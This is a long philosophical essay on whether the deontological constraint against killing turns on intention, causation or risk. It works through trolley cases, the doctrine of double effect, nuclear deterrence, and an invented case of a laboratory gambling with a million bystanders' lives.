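# Risking mass death for a good end: does the moral ban on killing turn on the act or the intention?

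## What the constraint on killing is, and a case that divides its defenders

A constraint is a rule against doing something, even when doing it would produce the better outcome. The usual example is the rule against killing innocent people. Philosophers who believe in constraints call themselves deontologists, and they define their position largely by opposition to consequentialism. Lazar, a deontologist, summarizes consequentialism in *Duty and Doubt* as roughly the view that an act is permissible if and only if no other act open to the agent has a better outcome. A consequentialist can care a great deal about killing, but sees it as one bad thing among others, which enough good will outweigh.

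Two imaginary cases are now the standard illustrations of the disagreement. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985) gave both their best-known form. In Transplant, a brilliant surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs: two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs, and he declines. If the surgeon cuts him up anyway, he dies and the five patients live. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not do this.

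In the trolley case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen and its driver has fainted. A passer-by can throw a switch and send it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. Thomson judged that the passer-by may throw the switch, and most philosophers have agreed, though Thomson gave up that verdict decades later. Throwing the switch saves a net four lives, as the surgeon's killing would in Transplant. So the constraint on killing has to forbid what the surgeon does and, on the common verdict, permit what the passer-by does.

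One obvious difference is that the surgeon needs the young man. Thomson considered testing for this by imagining that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts. The passer-by could still save all five, but the surgeon could save nobody. Thomson thought the test too simple to explain the moral difference. If the side track looped back towards the five, so that only the lone workman's body would stop the trolley, the passer-by would need him too, and she could not believe that a bit of extra track made turning the trolley wrong. The test is still useful for checking whether a plan depends on its victim.

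### How strict the rule is, and whose rule it is

Deontologists disagree about how much good, if any, it takes to override a constraint. An absolute constraint is one that no amount of good can override. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2011), Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally treated the ban on intentionally killing the innocent as absolute. Kant also took an absolute position when he endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish".

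Moderate deontologists think constraints are strong but give way when enough is at stake. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore's *Deontological Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) uses an example in which torturing an innocent person would prevent a hidden nuclear device from exploding. An absolutist refuses to torture even if a million people will die, while a moderate might refuse if it would save two lives but agree if it would save a thousand. The point at which the constraint gives way is its stakes threshold. Some moderates set one fixed threshold for every constraint, while others let it rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so that killing someone takes far more to justify than punching them.

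It is hard to justify any particular threshold, such as a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. Alexander and Moore also describe an awkward result of any threshold. If it is a thousand and 999 people are in danger, someone could pull one more person into danger and so become free to kill an innocent person to save them all. Moderates tend to answer the charge of fanaticism better than absolutists do, but they have more trouble answering the charge of arbitrariness.

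On most accounts, constraints are also agent-relative, meaning that they give each person a duty about their own conduct rather than giving everyone a common goal of reducing the number of killings. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the paper that started the trolley discussion, Foot (1967) imagines a mad murderer, known to keep his promises, who will kill two people unless someone else kills one. If the aim were to have as few killings as possible, whoever faces this choice ought to kill. Deontologists think a person must not kill, even to prevent two killings by somebody else.

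If killing is so terrible, how can it be wrong to kill when doing so would leave fewer killings in the world? Critics call this the paradox of deontology. Some add that it is self-absorbed to keep one's own hands clean while things get worse for everyone else. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, answers that the paradox comes from misreading the rule. The rule is "do not kill", which applies to acts and does not tell people to minimise the number of killings. If it told them to prevent states of affairs in which somebody gets killed, it would be strange for it to matter who did the killing. This answer shows that the position is consistent, though a consequentialist will probably feel that it restates the position more clearly without making it less puzzling.

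### Intending, foreseeing, causing and risking

None of this determines what counts as breaking the rule. A person can be connected to someone else's death in at least four ways. To intend a death, in the strict sense Foot uses, is to aim at it as an end or as a means. To foresee a death is to believe that it will happen. To cause a death is to bring it about by one's own action, as opposed to failing to prevent it. To risk a death is to act in a way that might bring it about. All four occur together in an ordinary murder, so separating them requires more unusual cases.

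Foot describes some merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous, and people die. Some unemployed gravediggers sell the same oil because they want more graves to dig. Both groups foresee, risk and cause the deaths, but only the gravediggers intend them, since the merchants would have been just as happy had every customer survived. Foot adds, though people often forget it, that the merchants are murderers too. Philosophers who give weight to intention can agree, because they need claim only that the absence of intention sometimes makes the difference between a permissible act and a forbidden one.

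A person can also cause a death without foreseeing it, as a pharmacist may by handing over a bottle that the factory has mislabelled. A man who sees a baby lying face down in a puddle and walks on foresees the death without causing it, at least as most deontologists use the word "cause", though he may still be wicked. A sniper who misses has intended and risked a death but has not caused one. If someone has secretly unloaded the rifle, the sniper has not even risked a death, although, as Alexander and Moore point out, he must believe he has some chance of succeeding to count as intending it.

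The remaining case is risk alone. In Tenenbaum's example, a man wants to take a short cut in his truck across farmland where local children often run about, and they are too short for him to see from the cab. Suppose he drives across and hits nobody. He didn't want, predict or cause any deaths, but many people will still think he did something seriously wrong.

### Right given the facts, right given the evidence

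The sniper with the empty rifle is a difficult case because he did not risk a death given the facts, but did given everything he had reason to believe.

The same ambiguity affects "right" and "wrong", so Derek Parfit proposed separate senses of "wrong". The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* describes someone who leaves a baby to enjoy a piece of candy, not knowing that it contains a deadly poison. This is wrong in the fact-relative sense, because it would be wrong for a person who knew all the morally relevant facts. Whether it is also wrong in the evidence-relative sense depends on what the evidence gave that person decisive reason to believe. It is if the wrapper carried a plain warning, but not if nothing suggested poison.

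Parfit's definition works when the evidence points to one conclusion. Often the evidence points to several, with different probabilities, and then a broader notion is more useful. Lazar speaks of what is permissible given a person's imperfect information. In his example, a firefighter decides in the morning whether to burn off some scrub to reduce the danger of bushfires. If the wind changes in the afternoon and blows the fire towards town, starting it was wrong relative to the facts. But if the firefighter had no reason in the morning to expect the change, starting it may not have been wrong relative to the evidence. If a reliable forecast had predicted the change, lighting the fire would probably have been wrong relative to the evidence even if the wind then held.

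### The machine case

In the machine case, a laboratory has built a machine that might end a disease. If nobody starts it, the disease will kill two million people. If someone starts it, there is a 0.9 chance that it ends the disease and saves all of them, and a 0.1 chance that it kills one million bystanders. The bystanders do not have the disease and gain nothing from the cure. Nobody in the laboratory wants them dead, and the cure does not depend on them. If all one million vanished just before the machine was started, it would be exactly as likely to work. The staff know these probabilities and have no time to improve on them.

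The machine case has a forerunner in Foot's paper. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. His death would be of no use to anyone. Foot nonetheless thought making the gas was quite different from leaving one patient without a scarce drug to save five others with it. The death in her case is certain, though, whereas in the machine case the bystanders will most likely be fine, and the laboratory foresees only that they might die.

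Relative to the facts, the machine case is fairly simple. The laboratory should start the machine if it would work and harm nobody, and should not start it if it would kill a million people and cure no one. But nobody knows which is true, so the more useful question is whether starting the machine is right relative to the evidence.

The standard tool for such choices is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In expectation, starting the machine saves 0.9 × 2,000,000 = 1.8 million lives and kills 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 people. The expected death toll is then 300,000 (200,000 from the disease and 100,000 from the machine), compared with the 2 million who die if the machine stays off. A consequentialist who counts lives would therefore start the machine.

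For a deontologist, a favourable total is not enough to make the gamble permissible. In Transplant, the surgeon would certainly save a net four lives by operating, but still may not operate. Since a favourable total cannot by itself justify killing, it cannot by itself justify a gamble with killing either. Also, the machine kills either a million bystanders or none, so 100,000 deaths is not a possible outcome.

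Robert Nozick argued that one person's gain does not cancel another person's loss, because they are separate people with one life each and there is no larger social being who comes out ahead. The million bystanders would bear the burden of a cure that does nothing for them. This argument is powerful, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* includes a fair reply: a utilitarian (a consequentialist who adds up everyone's welfare) can think that smaller losses are better than larger ones, whoever bears them, without believing in any such being.

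Deontologists disagree about how much of the expected-value method they can keep. The most common argument for this method is that people who follow it do better in the long run. Lazar rejects this argument because constraints exist precisely to stop people from justifying acts by their long-run results. He still keeps the method as a possible framework, because its numbers can measure any kind of moral reason, not only welfare. Tenenbaum is more doubtful. Someone who refuses to lie because lying is disrespectful is not trying to produce as much respect as possible, so it is unclear what a probability multiplied by a quantity of disrespect would measure.

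Suppose a deontologist counts each death she causes as *w* times as bad as a death she fails to prevent. She will refuse to operate in Transplant if *w* is more than 5. She will refuse to start the machine only if *w* is more than 18, because 1.8 million divided by 100,000 is 18. With a weight of 10, she would refuse to operate but would start the machine. An absolutist cannot accept any finite weight, but an infinite one would forbid every act with the slightest chance of killing someone, including driving to the shops. If Tenenbaum is right, there may be no correct value of *w*.

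### Four views of what the constraint forbids

The sum also takes for granted that the constraint applies to the machine at all, and whether it does depends on what the constraint forbids. Alexander and Moore sort the main answers by what they take to involve a person's agency in a death. They are classifying what they call agent-centred theories, which ground constraints in each person's responsibility for his or her own agency. (They treat separately the theories that start from the victim's rights, above all a right not to be used as a means. The laboratory uses nobody, so that particular right is not at issue.)

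On the Intention view, the constraint forbids acting with the intention that an innocent person die, whether as an end or as a means. Those who hold this view accept some version of the doctrine of double effect, the principle that a proportionate good can justify a harm that one foresees but does not intend. On the Act view, the constraint forbids causing an innocent person's death by one's own action, whatever one intended. This view goes with the doctrine of doing and allowing, the principle that causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it. On the Combined view, the constraint forbids only killing that carries out an intention to kill.

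This scheme needs a fourth entry because it has no separate one for risk. Tenenbaum suggests that killing someone, possibly killing someone and seriously endangering someone are different kinds of act, rather than the same act at different probabilities. On the Endangerment view, knowingly exposing people to a serious risk of death is itself a constrained act, whether or not anyone dies.

The four views disagree about the laboratory. On the Intention view and the Combined view, starting the machine does not breach the constraint, because nobody intends the bystanders' deaths. On the Endangerment view, pressing the button breaches the constraint if a 0.1 chance of death is serious enough, even if the disease ends and everybody lives. A moderate deontologist could still argue that two million lives justify the breach. The case is most difficult for the Act view, on which whether the laboratory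 breaches the constraint depends on whether the bystanders die, and nobody can know that until the machine is running.

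## The view that the constraint forbids aiming at death

The laboratory's staff know what they are trying to achieve before they know what the machine will do. This gives the Intention view a practical advantage over the Act view, because people can tell whether an act would breach the constraint while they are still deciding. But reckless people often kill without aiming at anybody's death, and a rule against aiming at death does not forbid what they do. Defenders of the Intention view therefore need a second rule for deaths that people foresee or risk without intending. The doctrine of double effect combines the two rules.

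### From self-defence to a general doctrine

The doctrine grew out of an argument about self-defence. Augustine thought that a private person may not kill an attacker, because doing so shows an excessive love of one's own life. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas disagreed in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article of the *Summa Theologica*. He argued that a single act can have two effects, in this case saving the defender's life and killing the attacker. If the defender aims only at staying alive, the act can be lawful. But private people may not aim at killing, even to save themselves, though soldiers and officers of the law may. Defenders who use more force than they need act unlawfully, however good their intentions.

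Later Catholic writers turned this into a general test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. On this version, a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
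3. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Catholic tradition combines these conditions with its absolute ban on intentional killing. A secular philosopher can defend the weaker claim that a good large enough to justify causing a death as a side effect may be too small to justify causing it as a means.

The Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *War and Murder* (1961) that nobody can maintain absolute prohibitions without some such distinction. Suppose an innocent person will die unless someone does a wicked thing. If people were as responsible for the foreseen results of refusing as for their own acts, anyone who refused would be a murderer and could only weigh one evil against the other.

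Anscombe was just as critical of how Catholics had abused the doctrine. Some seventeenth-century writers treated intention as a private mental act that people could perform at will. On their view, a servant could permissibly hold the ladder for his criminal master as long as he was only trying to keep his job. Anscombe thought people intend the means they choose, whatever they tell themselves. A Catholic boy she knew had a schoolmaster who called the presence of the victims in Hiroshima and Nagasaki an accident, which she thought absurd.

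Anscombe also thought that an unintended killing can be murder. In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, Anscombe (1956) protested against Oxford's decision to honour the president who had ordered the atomic bombings. She accepted that people who attack military targets as carefully as they can will certainly kill some innocent people, and that this need not be murder. But "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder". *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* (Stuchlik 2024) reconstructs her theory from her published and unpublished papers. In this theory, murder has a hard core, the intentional killing of the innocent, and a blurred penumbra of unintended killings that are also murder. One of her examples is a man who burns down a house for the insurance money without caring whether anyone is inside.

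Aquinas similarly held that someone who kills by chance during a lawful activity is guilty of murder unless he took due care. So two of the most important sources for the Intention view forbid much more than the view itself does.

### The two bombers

The standard illustration of double effect comes from war. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, foreseeing that the blast will kill the civilians who live next to it. Both expect, with equal certainty, to kill the same number of people. Most people judge that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly. The doctrine explains the difference, because only the terror bomber needs the deaths. If every civilian had left town beforehand, the tactical bomber would still have flown the mission, but the terror bomber would have had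 no reason to.

The example makes the doctrine look a little more plausible than it is, because philosophers tend to tell it as though a military target and a clean intention were enough to justify the bombing, apart from some check on the number of deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with the rules of humanitarian law published by the International Committee of the Red Cross. These rules require attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and to give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. A tactical bomber who did neither would still not intend any civilian's death. The verdict on terror bombing is also disputed. Kamm argues in *Failures of Just War Theory* that it is sometimes permissible to intend harm to noncombatants.

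Anscombe's treatment of Hiroshima shows how much weight an absolutist puts on the distinction. She conceded that, given the conditions of 1945, dropping the bombs probably saved a huge number of lives. She still called it murder, because Truman had chosen the deaths of innocent people as his means. She also blamed those conditions on the Allies' insistence on unconditional surrender and their disregard of Japan's wish to negotiate. This criticism doesn't depend on double effect. People who defend a killing by the number of lives it saved often leave out how they helped make it seem necessary.

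### Why aiming at a death might be worse than foreseeing it

The bomber cases show that many people care about the distinction, but they don't explain why anyone should when the civilians die in both. Thomas Nagel gave one of the best-known answers, using an example with a much smaller harm.

A driver has crashed on a lonely road in winter, and the passengers are badly hurt. The driver finds a house and begs to borrow the car in the garage. The old woman there panics and locks herself in the bathroom, leaving her small grandchild outside. If the driver twisted the child's arm, the woman might say where the keys are. The pain would be minor compared with what the passengers stand to lose, yet the driver still seems to face a serious dilemma.

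Nagel's explanation starts from the idea that an aim guides what people do, so they keep track of the goal and adjust when things go off course. If twisting the child's arm doesn't hurt, the driver has to twist harder or try the other arm. When the child cries out, the pain that should make the driver stop is the driver's reason to go on. Nagel thought that evil ought to repel us, so people who let it guide them are acting directly against its negative value. Likewise, if the civilians survive in their shelters, the terror bomber has a reason to come back with bigger bombs, but the tactical bomber does not.

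On this account it doesn't matter whether the harm results from action or inaction. Nagel would object in the same way if the driver, for the same purpose, stood by while someone else twisted the child's arm. This distinguishes his position from the doctrine of doing and allowing.

Nagel himself raised the natural objection. A driver who twists the child's arm only as a means is pursuing the overall good, which includes rescuing the passengers, so why should his immediate aim matter so much? Nagel replied that this is how things look from an impersonal standpoint, but that people also have to act from their own standpoint, where causing pain matters much more. He thought the conflict between the two standpoints has no natural resolution. His account describes very well what feels terrible about aiming at evil, but a consequentialist can accept that description and still twist the arm.

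Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, approached the question from the victim's side, distinguishing two kinds of harmful agency. In direct agency, people are harmed at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something so that their involvement will further the agent's purpose. In indirect agency, the agent either intends no such involvement or intends one that doesn't contribute to the victims' harm. Quinn held that direct agency is not always wrong but takes a larger benefit to justify than indirect agency, because it adds to the harm an offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

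Quinn's rationale has the advantage of identifying who can complain. The civilians killed by the terror bomber can object that he treated their lives as material for his plan, while the tactical bomber's victims need a different objection. But Reibetanz (1998) points out in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect* that people can do some apparently permissible things for the same reasons that Quinn finds offensive. If those reasons make any act wrong, they make these acts wrong too, so the doctrine forbids some things it was supposed to permit.

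### What proportionality demands of the laboratory

Nagel's and Quinn's accounts both give little reason to object to what the laboratory does. The staff are not aiming at the bystanders' deaths, and if the machine ran without hurting anyone, they would not adjust it until it did. The bystanders also have no part in the plan. Pressing a button is neutral in itself, except on the Endangerment view, and the staff intend the cure, which does not come about through anybody's death. Whether they may press the button therefore depends on proportionality.

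The machine case fits double effect awkwardly because the machine can produce the good effect or the bad one, but not both. In the usual examples both occur, so that the factory is destroyed and the neighbours are killed. If the machine fails, the dead will have died for nothing. Suzanne Uniacke, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, extends double effect to such gambles with the example of a parent who throws a child out of a burning building, hoping that it will survive the fall. The extension seems reasonable, but the parent is a poor model for the laboratory. The child would have died in the fire and the throw improves its chances, whereas the machine raises the bystanders' risk from zero to 0.1 and offers them nothing.

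The parent also intends to expose the child to a risk, since throwing the child is the means of rescue. Someone can therefore intend a risk of death without intending a death. The laboratory staff intend neither, because the danger to the bystanders does not help the cure work. But suppose the staff could calibrate the machine only by first exposing the bystanders to it and watching their reactions. They would still not want anyone to die, and a traditional defender of double effect might see no forbidden intention. On Quinn's version, if the exposure killed people, this would be direct agency and much harder to justify.

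A closer precedent is Anscombe's case of Hero Smith, which Stuchlik found in many of her unpublished papers. Smith is driving a bomb out of town before it explodes and has no time to explain. A policeman jumps onto his car and blocks his view. Smith zigzags to shake him off, knowing oncoming traffic may kill the policeman, and it does. Anscombe thought nobody would accuse Smith of murder once the facts were known. So she accepted that someone may sometimes knowingly risk another's life to avert a disaster, and may be innocent even if the other person dies. She left it to case-by-case judgement how far this extends beyond one policeman.

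Peter Cataldo lists five considerations from the Catholic tradition for judging proportionality: how bad the effect is, how much it depends on the act, how closely it follows from the act, how certain it is, and how strong the obligation to prevent it is. The list includes probability without specifying how much it should count. Most accounts also require people to minimise the harm they foresee and to look for less harmful alternatives.

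Michael Walzer made this requirement more demanding. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he argued that soldiers must try to spare civilians and accept risks to themselves to do so, not merely have no wish to kill them. His example was the Free French airmen who flew low over occupied France, in greater danger from enemy fire, so that they would hit their targets and kill fewer people living nearby.

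By this standard the laboratory must spend its own money, warn the bystanders, and move them out of range if it can. Its staff should be willing to stand closer to the machine than anyone else if that would make an accident less likely. But most of what the laboratory could give up to protect the bystanders would be the patients' loss. Suppose a weaker setting would cut the danger from 0.1 to 0.05 and raise the chance of success to 0.95, but cure only 1.7 million people. In expectation, full power saves 1.8 million lives and kills 100,000 people, while the weaker setting saves 1.615 million and kills 50,000. The weaker setting thus saves 185,000 fewer people and kills 50,000 fewer, so someone who counts every death equally will choose full power, and only someone who counts a death the machine causes as more than 3.7 times as bad as a death from the disease will choose the weaker setting.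 Walzer's requirement suggests giving the bystanders some extra weight, but he was thinking of soldiers who risk their own lives, and here the loss would fall on 300,000 patients.

There is a similar gap in the proportionality condition itself. In expectation the machine saves eighteen people for each one it kills. If one compares the lives at stake, the ratio is only two to one. If one looks only at the outcome in which the machine fails, there is no good at all to set against a million deaths. Nothing in the four conditions tells the staff which of these comparisons to make, or what ratio would be enough. Critics such as Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre argue that whenever double effect seems to justify a killing, some more specific principle is doing the work. The machine case bears them out. If proportionality means only that the expected good must outweigh the expected harm, a defender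 of double effect will reason about the machine exactly as a consequentialist does. If it means something stricter, the stricter part has to come from somewhere else. (Michael Huemer goes further and argues that double effect does not escape the problem of risk at all.)

Anscombe did once suggest a limit, using the case of explorers trapped in a flooding cave. They can escape by moving a rock, but it will roll down and crush the head of a companion who is stuck. His death would be a side effect, but Anscombe proposed that moving the rock would still be murder if his death was certain, or very likely from the nature of the case. Stuchlik objects that this principle would also condemn a good deal of tactical bombing, since civilians who live beside a factory are very likely to die when it explodes. The principle would also probably permit the laboratory to go ahead, because a probability of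 0.1 does not make the deaths very likely, even though a million lives are at stake.

### Nuclear deterrence and conditional intentions

Nuclear deterrence raised the same questions about actual policy, with more lives at stake than in the machine case. It also raised the question of whether people can breach the constraint by intending deaths they hope never to cause.

The problem is older than nuclear weapons. In 1939 President Roosevelt asked the warring nations for assurances that they would not attack civilian populations. Britain gave one, with a reservation that Anscombe summarised as "If the Germans do it we shall do it too." Anscombe and Norman Daniel protested in a pamphlet the following year that deliberately attacking civilians was murder and that a policy of doing it would make Britain's war unjust.

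During the Cold War, the nuclear powers tried to prevent war by threatening to destroy each other's cities. Such a threat kills nobody if it works, but it may involve a conditional intention, which is an intention to do something if a certain condition is met. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) that it did, because a person who has resolved to kill innocent people if the enemy attacks has already formed a murderous will, even if the enemy never attacks. They rejected the possibility that the threat was a bluff, because deterrence is a public policy that depends on a great many people standing ready to fire when the order comes. They concluded that the West had to give up its deterrent, even if the Soviet Union kept its own and came to dominate.

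Gregory Kavka had defended the opposite conclusion in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). It is usually wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do, since intentions tend to lead to actions. A deterrent intention, however, is meant to prevent the occasion for acting on it. Kavka argued that if nothing else would prevent a terrible and unjust attack, it could be right to form the intention to retaliate, even though carrying it out would be wrong. He admitted that this has strange results. A thoroughly good person who saw that retaliation would be wrong could not sincerely intend it, and might have to become a worse person to protect everybody.

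Douglas Lackey opposed deterrence for a different reason. He objected to the risk that the policy imposed on innocent people, who were in danger whatever their governments intended.

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez seem to be right about what deterrence involves. An officer who has trained to destroy a city on command does more than foresee or risk the deaths of the people in it. Kavka's example challenges a different assumption, that forming the intention to destroy a city is itself forbidden, whatever good it does. Alexander and Moore describe a similar difficulty for any constraint on intentions alone. Such a constraint would seem to forbid someone from forming an intention to kill even when good would come of it and the person is sure they could not carry it out. An absolutist can reply that people who make themselves willing to massacre a city have already done something terrible. But a moderate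 deontologist, who would allow an actual killing if enough were at stake, can hardly forbid the intention.

Deterrence also creates a danger that nobody intends, because a false alarm or a faulty computer might start a war. In this respect it resembles the machine. A state could remove the conditional intention to kill civilians by aiming its missiles only at remote military bases, but it would still risk killing millions by mistake, so Lackey's complaint would still apply. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez would have to appeal to proportionality and fairness, as they must with the laboratory.

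### How close is too close?

The most common technical objection to double effect is that people can describe their intentions too narrowly. In Foot's classic example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers behind him as the water rises. The explorers have a stick of dynamite. Suppose they say they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse but would have considerable difficulty explaining where to draw the line.

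Jonathan Bennett raised the same problem about the terror bomber. The bomber's plan requires only that the civilians seem dead until the war is over. It would still have worked if they miraculously came back to life afterwards. So the bomber can say that he intends their apparent deaths and merely foresees their real ones. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if intended means are understood this narrowly.

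The traditional reply is that some harms are so close to what a person intends that they count as intended too, but closeness is hard to define. William FitzPatrick offers a definition in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*. He argues, roughly, that the fat man's death consists in his being blown to pieces, rather than being a later effect of it, so nobody can intend the one and treat the other as a side effect. This works well for the dynamite case. Stuchlik argues in *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021) that philosophers have exaggerated the problem, so that double effect needs no criterion of closeness.

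Quinn hoped to avoid the question of whether the terror bomber intends real deaths or only apparent ones. On his definition, it is enough that the bomber intends to involve the civilians in an explosion, that their involvement serves his purpose, and that it kills them. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) object that this definition also covers people who don't aim at evil. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library but would feel awkward with Sam there. He makes up a story about some music at the coffeehouse, Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver kills him on the way. Jack meets the definition because he deliberately involved Sam in something to further his own purpose and Sam died as a result, but all he aimed to do was get Sam out of the library with a fib.

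Quinn could answer that Sam's death came from the drive, and that Jack needed only his absence from the library. But Fischer and colleagues point out that the terror bomber can give the same answer. He needed the civilians only to appear dead, and they died because of how he produced that appearance. A definition broad enough to include the bomber also includes Jack, and narrowing it to exclude Jack may exclude the bomber too.

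Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless revised Quinn's version in *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014). They restrict their principle to cases in which the agent foresees the harm, which excludes Sam's accident, and they claim only that direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency, other things being equal. This is probably the most defensible form of the doctrine, though it gives up the absolute ban that Anscombe wanted the doctrine to protect. The closeness problem also remains, and according to *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, its strongest form is a dilemma that nobody has solved.

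The laboratory case does not depend on the answer, because the staff, unlike the explorers, don't have to redescribe what they intend. The problem of closeness is that the doctrine may fail to condemn people it should. On a very narrow account of intention, even laboratory staff who needed a million people to appear to die could say that they didn't intend anyone to die.

### Does intention bear on the act or on the agent?

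Other critics accept that intending and foreseeing are different, but deny that the difference affects what people may do. In one example, a dying patient in agony needs a dose of a painkiller large enough that it may kill him. (Specialists agree that properly administered opioids rarely kill patients, but philosophers still use the example.) The only doctor on duty stands to inherit his money and would give the injection in order to kill him. If her intention makes the injection impermissible, he has to stay in agony, although a doctor with a better motive could have given him the same dose. It seems more sensible to say that she may give the injection, even though her intention shows that she is a dreadful person.

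Thomson and T. M. Scanlon both pressed this objection. As Holton puts their shared thought, someone deciding whether an action is permissible should look outward, to the action. It would be odd for a pilot who wonders whether he may bomb a factory to begin by examining his own motives. In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon distinguishes using a moral principle beforehand to guide what one does from using it afterwards to assess how someone made a decision. He thinks that intention matters mainly to the assessment, and that double effect seems plausible because people confuse the two uses.

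According to Metapsychology's review of Scanlon's 2008 book *Moral Dimensions*, he explains the difference between the bombers with a principle about the use of destructive force in war. Roughly, soldiers may use such force if they can expect it to destroy something of military value and they keep the harm to civilians as low as they can. Destroying the factory meets this test, but killing civilians to frighten their government does not, whatever the pilot is thinking. One can fairly ask why frightening a government into surrender should not count as a military advantage. One could answer that it works only through the civilians' deaths, but that sounds a lot like double effect.

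FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, thinks the objection misunderstands how intention enters the doctrine. He distinguishes types of act from particular performances of them. He proposes, roughly, that permissibility depends on whether there is a good enough reason for an act of that type that does not require the victim's death. Relieving pain is such a reason for the injection, so the greedy doctor may give it too. There is no such reason for the terror raid. This answers the example, but it makes actual intentions matter much less than Anscombe or Nagel supposed. Howard Nye goes further in the same direction in *Objective Double Effect*. He suggests that benefits for some people count less in favour of an act, or not at all, if they come at the expense of others, whatever anyone intends.

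Ralph Wedgwood still treats the agent's real intentions as morally relevant but draws a weaker conclusion. He holds that there is normally a stronger reason against an act if its bad effect is intended, because people are more fully involved, as agents, in bringing about what they intend. That reason can still be outweighed, so the doctor's intention counts against her giving the injection, but the patient's agony may count for more.

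Defenders of double effect can also reply to Scanlon's diagnosis. Suppose a tactical bomber barely thinks about the civilians near the factory, while a terror bomber agonises for weeks and adopts his plan only to end the war sooner. The tactical bomber is the worse deliberator. If defenders of double effect were unknowingly assessing deliberation, they should find his raid harder to justify. They don't, which suggests they are not making the mistake Scanlon attributes to them.

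Suppose that one of the laboratory's technicians hates the bystanders and hopes that the machine will kill them. On the simplest form of the Intention view, she violates the constraint by pressing the button, while a colleague who pressed the same button without that hope would not. It is hard to see what difference this makes to the million people outside. FitzPatrick's version treats the two technicians alike, as Thomson and Scanlon do, because the reason for starting the machine is the same whoever starts it. Whether that reason is good enough then depends on how large a risk of killing people a cure can justify.

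## The view that the constraint forbids causing death by one's own act

On the Act view, the technician who hopes the bystanders will die is in the same position as the colleague who wishes them well. If either presses the button and the machine fails, that person has killed a million people, which the constraint forbids. Foot's merchants violate the same constraint because their oil kills the customers, so defenders of the Act view don't need a second one to condemn them.

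### What counts as killing someone

In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Alexander and Moore say that for a death to be a killing, the agent must will some movement and the willing must cause the death. Willing a movement is different from intending to kill. A man who fires a gun he believes to be empty wills only the movement of his finger, but if a bullet comes out and kills a passer-by, he has killed her. If an explosion instead throws him on top of her and the impact kills her, he has not killed her, because he willed no movement that caused her death.

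The death doesn't have to be likely either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a poisoner who adds small amounts of poison to her victim's meals. If he dies, she has killed him, even though there was a 20% chance the poison would not work. By the same reasoning, if the bystanders die, the laboratory will have killed them, even though there was a 90% chance they would survive.

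"Cause" is the difficult word. In a broad sense, people who forget to water a houseplant cause its death, because it would have lived if they had remembered. A constraint on causing death in this sense would forbid far too much. Someone with one rope, who can throw it either to one drowning person or to two others, would breach it whatever he did. The Act view therefore needs a narrower sense, and Alexander and Moore list five relations to a death that, according to various philosophers, fall short of causing it:

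- Omitting to prevent it. The man who walks past the baby in the puddle does not kill it, as he would by holding its head under water.
- Allowing it, in the narrow sense of removing a defence and so returning the victim to a morally appropriate starting point. A medical team may disconnect a patient from a machine that the team itself attached, if they could justifiably have given it to somebody else who would have benefited.
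- Enabling another person to cause it. A man drives terrorists to a place where they can kill a policeman, because otherwise his own family will die.
- Redirecting an existing threat from many people to fewer, as the passer-by does by turning the trolley.
- Accelerating a death that is about to happen anyway. A man is falling to his death and dragging his rescuer with him, and the rescuer cuts the rope.

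On this view, good enough consequences can justify these acts, which may otherwise be wrong, but could not justify a killing.

Some of the five are hard to accept as claims about causation. It seems more natural to say that the passer-by permissibly killed the lone workman than that he didn't cause the death. Redirecting seems to be on the list mainly to protect the usual verdict.

Removing a defence is also harder to classify than the medical example suggests. Suppose a firefighter puts a net under a man who has jumped from a burning building, and the man's enemy pulls it away. The enemy has only removed a barrier, but most people would say that he killed the man. Jonathan Schaffer points out that pulling the trigger of many guns also works by removing a barrier, so removing a barrier can't always count as merely allowing harm. McMahan classifies these cases by asking who provided the protection,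 whether it needs anything more from that person, and whether it has begun to work. The two cases differ on the first question, because the medical team provided the machine but the enemy did not provide the net.

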